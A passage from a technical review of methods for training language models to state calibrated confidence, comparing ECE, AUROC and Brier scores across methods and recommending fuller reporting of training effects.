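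| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Constant's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA-lite | 0.828 | 0.023 | 0.508 | 0.143 | 0.142 |
| Brier reward | 0.826 | 0.029 | 0.807 | 0.110 | 0.144 |
| CALIBER | 0.817 | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.115 | 0.150 |

CoCA-lite and CALIBER have nearly the same ECE, but CoCA-lite's confidence is useless for finding errors. Its Brier score is almost identical to that of a constant confidence, so it apparently learned little beyond the average accuracy. Of the three methods, the plain Brier reward has the best AUROC and Brier score, but ranking by ECE would put CoCA-lite ahead of it.

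Finlay and colleagues warn that a method that improves only one of ECE and AUROC can make the other worse. CALIBER itself sometimes improves only calibration. For the smaller model on GPQA, it cut ECE from 0.419 to 0.093, but AUROC barely changed (0.584 to 0.585). Its Brier score of 0.246 was slightly worse than the 0.236 from a constant confidence. In the same test, a simpler method that compares only the final confidence with the question's success rate had a much higher ECE (0.218) but a better AUROC (0.622).

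On TriviaQA, the larger model's early confidence averaged 0.899 for questions it went on to answer correctly and 0.885 for the others. Its final confidence, measured after it had reasoned and answered, averaged 0.797 for right answers and 0.525 for wrong ones. The model therefore gained nearly all of its information about errors between the two measurements.

The BigMathDigits results are probably slightly too favorable, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which stage of training to report for each method. They did not use the other datasets to make this choice.

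### Training agreement between answers

A developer can also train a confidence channel that the model never states. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* samples several answers to each question and, alongside the usual reward for correctness, rewards right answers for agreeing with the others and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. Confidence then comes from how concentrated the sampled answers are on one meaning. The agreement reward directly encourages separation between right and wrong answers. It is linear in the level of agreement, so a uniform level equal to the average accuracy has no special advantage, unlike under a Brier reward.

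| Model | ECE, before | ECE, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.108 | 0.747 | 0.834 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.868 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.805 |

These averages over four question sets use the same channel before and after training, so they are a fair test of the training's effect. The paper also reports better results than Damani and colleagues' method, but it measures that method by stated confidence, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the difference between the channels.

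### Reporting the effect of training

A report that gives only a lower ECE leaves open whether the model learned which answers are wrong or just learned its average accuracy. Several additions would settle the question:

- ECE, AUROC and accuracy before and after training, for the same channel and for each dataset separately.
- Resolution, and the Brier score next to that of a constant equal to the model's accuracy.
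- The untrained model's confidence after recalibration on labelled answers. If training only corrected the scale, Platt scaling on a few hundred answers could do the same at a tiny fraction of the cost. The main comparisons by Wang and colleagues and by Finlay and colleagues lack this baseline.
- The trained and untrained versions' confidence in the same stored answers.
- Results from several training runs, with the stage of training chosen on questions that the final test does not include.
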